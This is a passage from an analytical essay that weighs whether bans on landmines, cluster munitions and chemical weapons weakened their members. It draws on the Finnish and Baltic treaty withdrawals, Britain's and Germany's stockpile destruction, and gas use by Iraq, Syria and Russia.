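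Belarus joined in 2003 and by April 2017 had destroyed 3.4 million anti-personnel mines, some in joint projects with the European Union, Canada and Lithuania. Ivanova, who works for a Belarusian think tank, presents it as the only country in its neighbourhood still choosing to honour the treaty. But Belarus can give up its own mines and still count on those of its ally Russia. Some members need mines even less. In the Lieber Institute article, Sean Watts gives the example of the Marshall Islands, which has no army or land border and ratified in the same month that the four ministers announced their recommendation.

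The exits set off a wider Nordic debate. In December 2025 opposition parties in Denmark proposed leaving and called the ban naive, and members of parliament in Norway and Sweden have since made similar calls. The Danish foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, answered that there was nothing naive about wanting a world in which the rules of war apply. A survey by the Danish Red Cross, which campaigns against anti-personnel mines, found that 70 per cent of Danes thought their use should be prohibited, but it did not measure the mines' military value. Denmark and Sweden have no land border with Russia, so the ban should weaken their defences less than it would weaken Finland's.

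### Was the ban costly all along?

The Finnish government wrote in its bill that mines would have largely the same military importance today as before Finland joined the treaty. The Nordic Red Cross leaders treat this as an admission that Finland had no new reason to leave, but the chance of war can rise even if mines would be no more useful in one.

Suppose an invasion would cause 100,000 Finnish casualties, and giving up mines would add 3 per cent, the Dupuy Institute's figure. The ban would then add 3,000 casualties if Russia invaded. If the chance of invasion were 1 in 1,000 each year, that would be an expected 3 extra casualties a year. If the chance rose to 1 in 100, it would be 30, even though the mines were no more effective. These numbers are invented, apart from the 3 per cent, but the Finnish documents show the same reasoning. In 2012 the government called the threat of large-scale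 military force small. In 2024 it said that Finland must be able to fight a large-scale war lasting years.

The change in the threat therefore best explains Finland's exit. The ban had always left a gap, as the Defence Forces knew when they advised against giving up mines, but the gap mattered only in a war that few Finns then expected. If the ban had been a heavy burden from the start, the military probably would not have told Parliament in 2022 that it could manage.

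The threat from Russia does not explain the timing. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but none of the five countries announced that it would leave until three years later. In early 2023 Estonia was the only other EU country discussing withdrawal, and its government had not thought it necessary. In March 2025 the defence ministers of four of the countries jointly recommended withdrawal, and Finland announced its own plan to leave two weeks later. A country leaving alone would have drawn all the criticism, whereas a group could share it. Leaving therefore became politically easier at about the same time as staying came to seem riskier. The Finnish government warned that its own exit might make it easier for others to abandon arms control treaties.

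Signalling was certainly part of the reason. Finland's defence committee said that the possibility of Finnish mines would make an attacker less certain, and that people should see the exit as proof of Finland's "unshakeable" will to defend itself. But a government that wanted only to send a signal would have little reason to plan for a million mines at €100 million. Signalling explains Latvia's exit better than Finland's or Poland's.

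The withdrawals are even weaker evidence that the ban put these countries at a large military disadvantage because, as the defence committee pointed out in 2023, a state cannot leave the treaty during a war. A cautious government might leave even if it thought mines were only slightly useful, to avoid being stuck without them. The withdrawals show that five governments judged the freedom to use mines worth more than the criticism, but not how many soldiers they expected mines to save. Finland's government wrote that it could consider rejoining the treaty if the security situation improved.

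## Did banning cluster munitions weaken the countries that did it?

Most of Russia's European neighbours never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so they never had to decide whether to leave it. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Ukraine all stayed out in 2008, the year Russia fought a war with Georgia. Norway and Lithuania joined, but the members that gave up the largest stocks were western European states separated from Russia by other countries. The selection effect is therefore probably stronger here than for landmines. Britain and Germany are the best cases for testing whether the ban weakened its members, because both had large stocks and both expect to help defend countries that border Russia.

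### One shell, many small charges

An ordinary artillery shell bursts in one place, so soldiers in a trench usually survive unless it lands in their stretch of the trench. A cluster shell scatters its submunitions widely enough that a few are likely to fall into the trench. The main American type is the dual-purpose improved conventional munition, or DPICM, whose submunitions can pierce the thin armour on top of a vehicle as well as wound people nearby.

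Jack Watling and Justin Bronk cite US Army data from Vietnam in RUSI's *Giving Ukraine Cluster Munitions is Necessary, Legal and Morally Justified*. According to the data, American gunners killed one enemy soldier for every 13.6 ordinary 155-millimetre shells they fired and one for every 1.7 cluster shells, so a cluster shell killed eight times as many on average.

That ratio is probably too high for a modern war. Gunners choose a shell to suit the target, and if they saved cluster shells for troops caught in the open, those shells would have killed more people per round even if they were no better than other shells against the same target. Dual-purpose shells were not widely used until after Vietnam, so the figures probably describe an older type.

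The drawback is that some submunitions don't explode. The United States dropped about 270 million on Laos between 1964 and 1973, and roughly 30 per cent failed, according to Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026). That left about 80 million in the ground. Laos's national clearance agency has dealt with 2.08 million items of all kinds since 1996.

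When the United States sent cluster shells to Ukraine, the Pentagon said that no more than 2.35 per cent of their submunitions would fail to explode. Herby and Gabelnick (2024), in *No, NATO doesn’t need to return to failed cluster munitions*, give a historical failure rate of 5 to 40 per cent, depending on the model and its age. Gabelnick directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

Watling and Bronk answer that ordinary shells fail too, and that the Russian military considers up to a fifth of its own munitions unsafe. But a cluster shell carries 72 submunitions, by their count, and any of them can fail. Using the Vietnam figures, killing one soldier takes about 122 submunitions, which would leave about 3 duds at the Pentagon's failure rate and between 6 and 49 at the historical rates. Killing one soldier with ordinary shells would leave about 3 duds even if a fifth of them failed.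 Cluster shells therefore leave about as many duds as very unreliable ordinary shells on the most favourable assumption, and more on the others, although an unexploded artillery shell is bigger and easier to see.

Duds also hinder the army that fires them. Herby and Gabelnick cite an American audit of the 1991 Gulf War, which found that ground units sometimes stopped moving because they feared unexploded submunitions. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Third Infantry Division listed DPICM among the war's "losers" and asked whether it was a Cold War relic. Its commanders had been reluctant to fire it but "had to" because they had no alternative. Opponents of the weapon quote the commanders' reluctance, but the lack of an alternative is an argument for keeping it until a replacement exists.

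Herby and Gabelnick also point to Kosovo in 1999, where tens of thousands of British submunitions destroyed only a few dozen military objects, according to Britain's defence ministry. But that air campaign was against an army that had hidden and scattered its vehicles, about the worst target for an area weapon. British officers reached the opposite view in exercises against large formations. According to *Bomblets away*, a British brigadier wrote in 2019 that American DPICM had "saved the day time and again" in division-level exercises. Exercises have the same weakness as the landmine simulations, because someone must decide beforehand how many vehicles a cluster shell destroys.

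### What Britain and Germany did instead

Britain declared about 190,000 cluster munitions holding some 39 million submunitions, and had destroyed them by the end of 2013. Germany destroyed about 570,000, holding some 63 million submunitions, and finished in 2015. According to Handicap International, States parties have destroyed 179 million submunitions, and more than half of these were British or German. Germany still keeps 50 cluster munitions for training and research.

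Both countries replaced area weapons with accurate ones. Their rocket launchers used to fire the American M26, which scattered 644 submunitions, and now fire a satellite-guided rocket with a single warhead and more than twice the range. The Royal Air Force replaced its anti-tank cluster bomb with Brimstone, a missile that homes in on one vehicle.

Germany also kept the SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions. Each drifts down on a parachute, scans the ground with radar and heat sensors, and fires a metal slug through the roof of any vehicle it detects. The shell is legal because it meets the treaty's five conditions for an exception. France and Sweden make a similar shell, BONUS, and Ukraine has received both types.

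Sensor-fuzed shells are designed to hit vehicles, so they are little use against a platoon in a trench. The treaty thus left its members with a good replacement for the dual-purpose shell against vehicles, but a poorer one against infantry. To attack infantry, members' armies must fire more ordinary shells, use drones, or buy something like the rocket that the United States developed for its own forces, which throws roughly 180,000 tungsten fragments over a wide area and leaves no submunitions. The treaty permits that rocket, though the United States, which paid to develop it, has not joined.

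Finland set aside €200 million to replace its landmines, but no comparable total seems to exist for replacing cluster munitions in Britain or Germany, and both countries would have wanted guided rockets anyway. The rockets cost well over $100,000 each, so neither country can fire them as freely as it could have fired shells. Their accuracy also depends on satellite signals, which Russia has learned to jam in Ukraine. Cluster munitions cover several football pitches, so they lose much less effectiveness when their aim is off.

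### Ukraine and the shell shortage

Russia and Ukraine, both outside the treaty, have used cluster munitions. Russia fired thousands of rockets and other cluster rounds into Ukrainian cities, especially Kharkiv, in the first weeks of the invasion. Ukraine had a small stock and used it only a few times before mid-2023.

On 7 July 2023 the United States announced that it would send Ukraine DPICM cluster shells. President Biden said stocks of ordinary 155-millimetre shells could not keep up with Ukrainian demand, according to The Strategist's *Why Ukraine needs cluster munitions*. Ukraine promised not to fire the cluster shells into populated urban areas. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that allies that had joined the treaty banning cluster munitions understood the decision, according to IDSA's *US Cluster Munitions for Ukraine*. The United States had made at least seven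 shipments by October 2024, some apparently through Germany, which is a party to the treaty, according to Particle News' *New monitor report finds over 1200 civilian casualties from cluster munitions*.

Watling had co-written the case for sending the shells, but RUSI's *Clash over use of controversial cluster munitions in Ukraine* (2023) records him telling the *New York Times* that their initial effect would be "modest" and would make Ukrainian artillery "a little more lethal". He expected the main gain later in the year, when Ukraine would have more ammunition than it would otherwise have had. He and Bronk had also argued that with more effective shells, each gun barrel would achieve more before it wore out, which happens after about 1,800 rounds.

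Events at the front support his view, up to a point. The cluster shells arrived about a month into the Ukrainian counteroffensive, which still stalled. They may have helped more in the defensive battles that followed, but the only figure for those months is an estimate, cited by the think tank Policy Exchange, that they caused more than 300,000 casualties. It comes from an October 2024 article by John Nagl and Dan Rice, two Americans who also want NATO members to leave the treaty. Ukraine's general staff put total Russian casualties at about 230,000 in early July 2023 and about 670,000 in mid-October 2024. The estimate isn't believable, because cluster munitions would have had to cause about two-thirds of that 440,000 increase at a time when most of Ukraine's shells were ordinary ones and drones were taking over much of the killing.

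Nobody seems to have published a better estimate, but one would depend on how many cluster shells an army uses, how effective they are, and whether it can get more ordinary shells to replace them. Suppose that a tenth of an army's shells are cluster shells, and that each is as effective as eight ordinary ones, as in Vietnam. If the army replaces them one for one with ordinary shells, its artillery loses about 41 per cent of its effect. If each cluster shell is only as effective as two ordinary ones, the loss is about 9 per cent. To make up the difference, the army would need 70 per cent more shells in the first case and 10 per cent more in the second. In 2023 Ukraine's allies couldn't make enough ordinary shells at any price, so the cluster shells mattered.

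Smaller reserves of ammunition are the clearest disadvantage that the war in Ukraine has revealed for States parties, and they matter more than the loss of cluster munitions' special properties. Members have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions since 2008. Ukraine was firing about 6,000 shells a day in 2023, so the same number of shells would have lasted it about eight months. This comparison overstates the loss, because many of the 1.49 million were bombs and rockets, and many were near the end of their safe life and would have been scrapped anyway. But the shells that the United States sent were old too, and Ukraine was glad to have them. Britain and Germany had destroyed a reserve that they could not rebuild quickly.

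### The case for leaving

The fullest argument that Britain should leave the cluster munitions ban comes from Policy Exchange. Verdirame, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions*, call the bans on landmines and cluster munitions products of the years after the Cold War, when Britain did not expect to fight for its survival. They say that Gordon Brown, then prime minister, accepted the cluster ban in 2008 against intense opposition from the United States and the British armed forces. They think European governments could accept the ban on the assumption that American stocks would be available in a major war, and that this assumption is now unsafe.

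They argue on military grounds that one cluster munition can do the job of several ordinary shells, which saves ammunition, and that cluster munitions make attacking harder by forcing an enemy to spread out. They expect a war between Russia and NATO to be more mobile than the one in Ukraine, with large Russian armoured units that cluster munitions could destroy while those units were gathering. They also warn that Britain, which was then considering sending troops to Ukraine, could lose its chance to leave the treaty if it waited.

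The warning about timing is sound, as it is for landmines, but the military case is weaker. It relies on the 300,000 figure, and its evidence does not fit its forecast. Ukraine's cluster shells proved useful against infantry in trenches, but the authors expect Britain to face columns of armour. Sensor-fuzed shells and Brimstone are legal and probably better against those columns. Drones already force both armies in Ukraine to spread out.

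Britain has no cluster munitions, so if it left the treaty it would also have to buy them or build a production line, with money that could go to ordinary shells or the tungsten rocket. Ukraine benefited from them because another country had a large unused stock. The paper compares an army that has cluster munitions with one that doesn't, but the defence ministry has to choose what to buy next.

They also worry about the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of northern European states, because Britain might command troops who use weapons it considers illegal. This would be a new problem with landmines, but Britain has had it with cluster munitions for years, since Finland, Estonia and Latvia never joined the cluster munitions ban.

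Herby and Gabelnick wrote their reply to Nagl and Rice some months before the Policy Exchange paper came out, but it applies to both. They argue that cluster munitions are inaccurate and have been overtaken by better weapons, and that those who want to return to cluster munitions offer no analysis of how well they work. They quote a Dutch military representative who said in April 2024 that his country prefers munitions that hit their targets directly. But Dutch officials have a policy to defend, and the complaint about missing analysis also applies to Herby and Gabelnick, whose examples stop in 2003.

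Droege and Brehm, two ICRC lawyers writing mostly about landmines, respond to the claim that such treaties put a state at a disadvantage in war. They argue that the laws of war have never let a state defend itself by any means it likes, and that the rules protect its own civilians even when the enemy ignores them. These are good reasons to accept a military disadvantage, but they aren't evidence that it is small.

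### Lithuania leaves and Poland can't

Lithuania is the only State party that has acted on the argument that the ban weakens its members. It gave notice of withdrawal in September 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Its defence minister, Dovilė Šakalienė, called the decision a "strategic message" that the country was ready to use "absolutely everything" to defend itself. Lithuania had never reported owning any cluster munitions, so leaving did not immediately change its arsenal. It did allow the country to buy them, or to accept them from the United States in a crisis.

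The next day Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland was considering withdrawing from the cluster munitions treaty (Liang 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Poland can't withdraw, because it never joined. Verdirame and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe Poland as a former supporter of both the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, though a few pages later they list it among the countries that stayed out of the latter. Human Rights Watch reports evidence of recent cluster munition production in Poland.

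Campaigners feared that Lithuania's withdrawal would lead other states to leave. Cluster Munition Monitor warned in September 2025 of a "wider domino effect" and blamed Lithuania's decision for damage to the landmine treaty. No other state has left the cluster treaty since. This may be because the states most likely to want to leave had mostly never joined, rather than because members are loyal to the treaty.

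The members' working paper for their third review conference, held in Vientiane, Laos, in September 2026, listed slower accessions, Lithuania's withdrawal and continued use, transfer and production among the growing challenges (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026). Vanuatu, which has no army, was the only state to have joined in the previous year. The Laotian prime minister asked for faster clearance and more help for victims. The new five-year plan goes further than earlier ones on climate and the environment, according to CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026). These priorities are sensible for a treaty whose members have already destroyed all the stocks they declared, but they do not help a defence ministry that is short of shells.

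Members still appear to be complying with the treaty. Handicap International finds no report or accusation of a State party using cluster munitions since 2008. But the treaty is becoming less effective at restraining countries outside it. Chatham House's *Supplying Ukraine with cluster bombs sends the wrong message to the world* (2023) credited the treaty with a pause in use by some states that never joined, including the United States. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, and only Russia also voted against it. Thailand used cluster munitions against Cambodia in 2025, and Iran fired them at Israel repeatedly in 2026.

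None of those wars was between a country that had joined the treaty and one that had not. Members have seldom fought the kind of war that would show whether the ban weakened them. Iraq, which joined in 2013, fought Islamic State for more than three years without cluster munitions and won, but it had American air support and its enemy had no air force. A Russian attack on a NATO member would be a very different test.

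### Borrowing an ally's shells

Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions lets members fight beside non-members that use these weapons. Verdirame and colleagues say that Britain and most of European NATO relied on this when they joined. A member can't expressly ask for cluster munitions when the choice of munition is entirely its own. But a British commander can call for American artillery fire on a Russian battalion, and the Americans can choose which shells to fire.

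European states that have not banned cluster munitions add to the supply that could support allies that have. British troops are stationed in Estonia, which in early 2023 was considering sending German-made cluster shells to Ukraine. Germany is building up a brigade in Lithuania. Finland holds a wartime stock, and Romania and Poland are producing cluster munitions. A British or German unit on NATO's eastern flank would probably have an ally's cluster shells within range, so the ban would weaken it less than its own country's lack of stocks suggests.

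The arrangement depends on the supplier, though. Ukraine, which faced no legal obstacle, waited more than sixteen months after the invasion for American cluster shells, and by September 2025 the Trump administration had sent none. Türkiye has had to ask Washington before passing on American-made rockets, missiles and shells that it has stored for decades, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026). In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to move nearly 50,000 of these weapons, partly through private companies in Bulgaria, which is a State party and has promised never to help with such transfers.

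Article 21 also covers only allies who are fighting. If the United States sent a State party weapons but no troops, as it has with Ukraine, the State party could not legally accept cluster shells. It would have to rely on ordinary shells, which other countries would be requesting at the same time.

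## Did chemical weapons pay for those who kept or used them?

Chemical weapons provide more evidence than cluster munitions, because members of the cluster munitions treaty have hardly ever fought an enemy that still used the weapon. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran for most of the 1980s, before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and kept using them. Ukraine and several Western governments accuse Russia, also a member, of using them in Ukraine since 2022.

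As with mines, the harm gas did doesn't show how much a state loses by going without gas when its enemy has it. Lacking an arsenal like Iraq's put Iran at a disadvantage only if Iran could have used one to win battles or to deter Iraq from using gas. Otherwise, Iranian soldiers would have suffered from Iraqi gas even if Iran had gas too. Deterrence matters more for gas than for mines, because armies don't lay mines to stop the other side from laying them.

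### Iraq's victories in 1988

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their manufacture or storage. Iraq broke it. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* points out that the protocol did not bar Iran from building its own arsenal.

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. By mid-1982 Iran had retaken almost all its territory and refused a ceasefire. Iraq then faced mass infantry attacks by a more populous enemy and began to use gas systematically. Iraq later declared to UN inspectors that it had used about 2,500 tons of mustard gas and nerve agents between 1983 and 1988, according to the Wilson Center's *We attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us*.

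Most researchers think gas rarely affects who wins a war. It can't destroy equipment, masks and protective clothing protect soldiers from it, and the wind can blow it back on the army that released it, as happened to the British at Loos in 1915. Asadzade (2024), in *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by*, agrees that this is generally true but argues that the Iran-Iraq War was an exception. In April 1988 Iraq took 36 hours to recapture the al-Faw peninsula, which Iran had held for two years. Iraq used its most lethal agents during this period, and within four months it had regained everything it had lost since 1983.

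Evidence from the time supports part of this. On 28 April 1988 Charles Allen, the US intelligence officer responsible for warning the government of coming crises, told the head of the CIA that gas had "contributed significantly" to Iraq's victory at al-Faw (Allen 1988, *Iraq -- Likely Increased Use of Chemical Warfare*). The Los Angeles Times' *Iraqis’ Use of Poison Gas Stirs Fears of Proliferation* cited military sources in Baghdad and Tehran who said Iraq had used gas liberally in four major attacks that year.

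But Iraq had also used gas heavily from 1983 to 1986, when it was losing ground, and gas did not stop Iran from capturing al-Faw. By 1988 Iraq had rebuilt its army and vastly outnumbered the Iranians, who were running short of volunteers and money. The United States was giving Iraq maps and images of Iranian positions. From February that year, Iraq was also firing missiles at Tehran and other cities that it could not previously reach. Iraq might have won the battles of 1988 without gas, though probably more slowly and with more losses. Allen's judgment that gas "contributed significantly" fits this evidence better than Asadzade's suggestion that it was arguably decisive.

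Asadzade's stronger evidence concerns the ceasefire, which Iran accepted in July 1988 after years of insisting that it would fight until Saddam Hussein fell. Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's supreme leader, explained the decision in a letter to officials, citing among his reasons "the enemy's extensive use of chemical weapons and our inability to neutralize them". Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, then acting commander of the armed forces, later said that Iraq's attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March had shown what Iraq could do to an Iranian city such as Tabriz.

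Both men had a motive to emphasise gas, since it let them explain a humiliating reversal without blaming their own strategy. Even so, the fear was reasonable. The attack on Halabja killed about 5,000 people, and an earlier one on the Iranian town of Sardasht killed 130 and injured 8,000. These deaths were a small part of a war in which HistoryNet puts total casualties between one and two million, but Iran's leaders worried about the same thing happening in Tehran, which Iraqi missiles could now reach.

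Iran seems to have refrained from using gas mainly out of weakness. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times thought its stock was a small fraction of Iraq's and that this was a key reason it did not seriously retaliate. Historians still dispute whether Iran used any gas. A larger Iranian arsenal might have deterred the attack on Sardasht, but it might also have led to more attacks on cities. Allen warned of a small but growing chance that one side would gas the other's cities and suffer the same in return.

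### Iraq's penalty came late

Iraq faced almost no political consequences during the war. UN specialists confirmed that gas had been used against Iranian troops, but the Security Council's first resolution to condemn its use, in February 1986, did not name Iraq. The council named Iraq a month later, but in a declaration, which carries less legal weight than a resolution. Many Western governments saw Iraq as a useful counterweight to revolutionary Iran. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, American intelligence had confirmed Iran's complaints by 1983 and described "almost daily" Iraqi use. Allen wrote that the muted response was lowering the political risk of further attacks.

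The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, judged that Saddam believed chemical weapons had halted Iran's offensives and that unconventional weapons had saved his regime more than once. He also thought these weapons had kept American troops out of Baghdad in 1991, according to the Washington Institute's *Understanding Saddam*, though American leaders gave other reasons for stopping.

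Saddam Hussein's reputation for using gas later hurt him. After the 1991 war, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical weapons and made lifting sanctions conditional on disarmament. By 2003 Iraq had no militarily significant stock left, but the suspicion that it still had one gave the United States its main public argument for invading. Gas helped Iraq win some battles and perhaps get a better ceasefire, but the country then spent twelve years under sanctions before its government was overthrown. Gas was only one reason for that, since Iraq had also invaded Kuwait.

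### Why protection matters so much

At Ypres in April 1915, German chlorine killed 1,100 unprotected Allied soldiers and cleared miles of trenches. Once both armies had masks, gas still caused suffering but rarely broke a defensive line. Similarly, Asadzade reports that from 1987, as Iranian troops improved their protection, Iraq shifted its chemical attacks toward civilians.

A modern army has detectors, protective masks and suits, and units that decontaminate people and vehicles. Its soldiers mostly survive a chemical attack, but they fight more slowly because the equipment is hot and makes it harder to see, speak and handle weapons. Troops attacking through the same area need protection too, so they lose some of the advantage. An unprotected force loses many more people and may abandon its position. Militias and civilians usually have little protection because it takes money and training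 before a war starts.

| Attack | Who was exposed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ypres, 1915 | Soldiers without masks | 1,100 |
| Sardasht, 1987 | Townspeople | 130 |
| Halabja, 1988 | Townspeople | About 5,000 |
| Douma, 2018 | Families in basements | At least 43 |
| Ukraine, February 2022 to July 2025, more than 9,000 attacks | Soldiers | At least 3 directly |

The table exaggerates the value of protection, because most of the agents reported in Ukraine are far less lethal than those used at Halabja. But the chemicals alone cannot explain so large a difference. Chlorine is much weaker than nerve gas, yet it killed large numbers of soldiers at Ypres.

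This also helps explain why the great powers gave up gas but kept mines. They prepare to fight each other, and gas works worst against armies as well equipped as theirs. Protective equipment stays legal, so a rich member can give up gas and still defend itself against it. In 1991 Iraq still had a chemical arsenal but did not use it against the American-led coalition, which had protective equipment and could have retaliated with far worse weapons. Most States parties cannot threaten comparable retaliation, and many have much less protective equipment, so the ban may protect them more than it protects the United States.

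### Syria joins the treaty and keeps using gas

Syria was still outside the Chemical Weapons Convention on 21 August 2013, when rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people. The United States prepared to bomb Syria, but dropped the plan when it agreed a deal with Russia under which Syria would surrender its chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention on 14 October, and by August 2014 its declared stockpile was gone.

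In *Nowhere to Hide*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, Schneider and Lütkefend (2019) examined 498 reports of chemical attacks in Syria between 2012 and 2018 and accepted 336. They attributed 98 per cent of these attacks to the government and the rest to Islamic State, and found that about 90 per cent came after the August 2013 attack. At least 89 per cent involved chlorine, a common industrial chemical. By May 2020 GPPi had substantiated 349 attacks out of 519 reports.

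Schneider and Lütkefend counted an attack if it had at least one highly reliable source or two independent secondary ones, so some of the 336 may be mistaken. They suspect that the true total is higher, because reporting was haphazard in the first years of the war. If so, the 90 per cent is probably a little too high, since most of the missing attacks would date from before Syria joined. Several hundred attacks after it joined would still leave no doubt that Syria cheated.

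The Syrian government did not use gas mainly to win battles. Schneider and Lütkefend mapped 58 chlorine attacks during a rebel offensive in Idlib province between March and June 2015, when government forces were losing badly. Only three hit places the two sides were fighting over. Rebels had trapped up to 150 government fighters in a hospital outside one city, but helicopters dropped chlorine on villages that lay five and six settlements behind the front instead of on the besiegers. In 2014, residents of Kafr Zita, a small town in Hama province, noticed that attacks followed rebel advances nearby.

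Schneider and Lütkefend conclude that the Syrian government used gas as collective punishment. The government was short of soldiers, so it used gas, sieges and ordinary bombs to make life in rebel areas unbearable until people fled or turned against the rebels. Chlorine killed relatively few people, with 188 recorded deaths and more than 5,000 injuries, but it reached families sheltering from shells in basements.

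The researchers argue that the strategy worked. More than half of Syria's population left their homes. In one survey of refugees, up to 71 per cent of those from neighbourhoods where there had been violence would accept a compromise with the government, against 35 per cent of those from areas the war had not reached. Rebel commanders told the researchers that their failure to protect civilians had broken them. But gas was a small part of the violence, and neither the survey nor the interviews separate its effect from that of barrel bombs and hunger. The evidence that terror worked is fairly strong, but it is harder to tell how much of the terror came from gas.

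### The surrender of Douma

The attack on Douma is the best evidence that gas itself made a difference. By April 2018 Douma was the last rebel-held town outside Damascus, and the rebels were planning to hold out for better terms. On 7 April a chlorine attack there killed at least 43 people. The next day the town surrendered, and more than 21,000 fighters and civilians left for northern Syria. A fighter from a rebel group in the area said that chemical weapons had "settled the equation". A member of the negotiating committee said that fear of another attack had renewed the pressure to give in.

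Syria and Russia denied that the Syrian government was responsible. In January 2023 investigators from the OPCW, the treaty's inspection body, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine.

Douma would probably have surrendered soon even without the chlorine attacks. The government had surrounded it, food and medicine were short, and neighbouring towns had already surrendered. First responders counted more than 23,000 projectiles in the campaign against the surrounding district and only 19 chlorine attacks. The gas seems to have brought the surrender forward, perhaps by days or weeks, and so spared the government a street battle. That was a military gain, but it came against people who had no protection and could not escape.

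### What Syria paid

The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase on 7 April 2017, three days after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhoun. A year later the United States, Britain and France struck several Syrian government sites in response to a chemical attack on Douma. In a study published in early 2019, Schneider and Lütkefend found no sarin attacks since the first strike and no chlorine attacks since the second, and credited the strikes with restoring deterrence. But chlorine attacks continued for a year after the first strike, and by the time of the second the government had less need of them because it had just captured the last rebel area near the capital.

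They thought one early salvo against the helicopter fleet in 2014 would have done much more, because the same helicopters dropped both chlorine and ordinary bombs. The penalties Syria faced did little to weaken the war effort that its gas attacks supported.

Sanctions were a heavier burden, but most were unrelated to chemical weapons. The United States and the European Union imposed them from 2011 because the Syrian government was killing protesters. The United States later added measures aimed at the chemical programme, including sanctions on 271 employees of a government research centre in April 2017. The Arab League suspended Syria in 2011, also over the repression, and readmitted it in 2023 despite what it had done since.

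The treaty's members did not penalize Syria until April 2021, when they voted 87 to 15 to suspend its voting rights in the OPCW, the first time they had done this to any state. By then Syria had been breaking the treaty for seven years. Gas had helped President Bashar al-Assad recover territory, but his army was not willing to defend it. He fell in December 2024, when the army collapsed before a rebel offensive and his foreign allies could not or would not save him.

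### Russia's gas in Ukraine

The chemical weapons ban binds both Russia and Ukraine, and it prohibits even tear gas in war. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. It imposed sanctions for both, according to The Moscow Times' *Dutch and German Intelligence Say Russia Increasingly Uses Chemical Weapons in Ukraine* (2025).

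The OPCW has confirmed the presence of tear gas but not chloropicrin. OPCW (2024) sent samples from a Ukrainian trench to two laboratories, which separately found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and in the soil beside it. In its second report, OPCW (2025) found CS at an observation post and a resting position in the same region. Euromaidan Press' *“Lilac” CS gas, outlawed since 1925, is now Russia’s silent weapon* goes too far in calling a third set of findings confirmation that Russia had used the gas, because the inspectors' task was to establish whether the grenades came from the front line, not who had used them (Arms Control Today, *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*).

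Dutch and German intelligence services went further in July 2025, saying they had confirmed that Russian troops were using chloropicrin as well as tear gas. They described the use of both as standard practice, with support from military leaders and a growing research programme (Dutch Ministry of Defence, *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine*, 2025). The agencies did not publish the underlying evidence, and Reuters could not verify it (*Russian use of chemical weapons against Ukraine 'widespread', Dutch defence minister says*, 2025). Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them, which Ukraine denies.

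Ukraine's latest evidence concerns a single attack in September 2024, when a Russian drone dropped a grenade into a Ukrainian trench. OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed the tear gas CS in samples investigators took. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, reports that the OPCW judged Ukraine's handling of the evidence to meet its standards. Russia's envoy replied that the 79-page report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. The laboratory findings don't depend on the post, but the claim that Russian soldiers dropped the grenade might partly depend on it.

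The gas appears to kill very few people directly. Ukraine had counted more than 9,000 attacks by July 2025 and linked at least three deaths to them, while more than 2,500 wounded soldiers had reported symptoms. Russia uses the gas to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of trenches so that its troops can shoot them or hit them with other weapons. The Dutch government says this tactic has caused far more Ukrainian losses than the gas itself, but gives no number.

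As with mines, the direct casualty figures understate the effect of gas, because other weapons kill soldiers affected by it. But some of those soldiers would have died anyway if Russia had attacked the same trenches with explosives. Nobody seems to have estimated how many more died because of the gas.

Russia's gain is probably modest. By November 2026 Ukraine had counted more than 14,000 cases of alleged Russian chemical weapons use, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). That is about eight a day since the invasion, along a front of roughly a thousand kilometres. Gas may help a squad take a trench, but Russia's advances over the same period were slow and came with heavy losses. Ukraine probably loses even less by keeping the ban, because using tear gas in return would have brought it only similar local gains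 and would have risked the support of the governments that arm it.

### What Russia has paid

Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in November 2023, the first time it had been off the council in the organisation's history, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023). It has failed to win one back every year since:

| Year | Votes for Russia |
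|---|---|
| 2023 | 65 |
| 2024 | 56 |
| 2025 | 51 |
| 2026 | 46 |

Russia got 65 votes in 2023, one short of the 66 it needed, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. The figure for 2024 comes from 112.ua's *Russia has once again failed to secure a seat*, and the latest from UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026). Russia probably lost most of this support because of the invasion itself. Its votes kept falling as evidence about gas accumulated, but the war was also getting longer.

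Russia's loss of its seat on the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons matters less because Russia remains a full member. The sanctions on Russia for using gas are also small compared with those for invading Ukraine. A government already under heavy sanctions loses little more by breaking another treaty, so the states most tempted to use gas in a war are often the ones that others can punish least. Syria was in the same position after 2011.

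### Have the holdouts gained anything?

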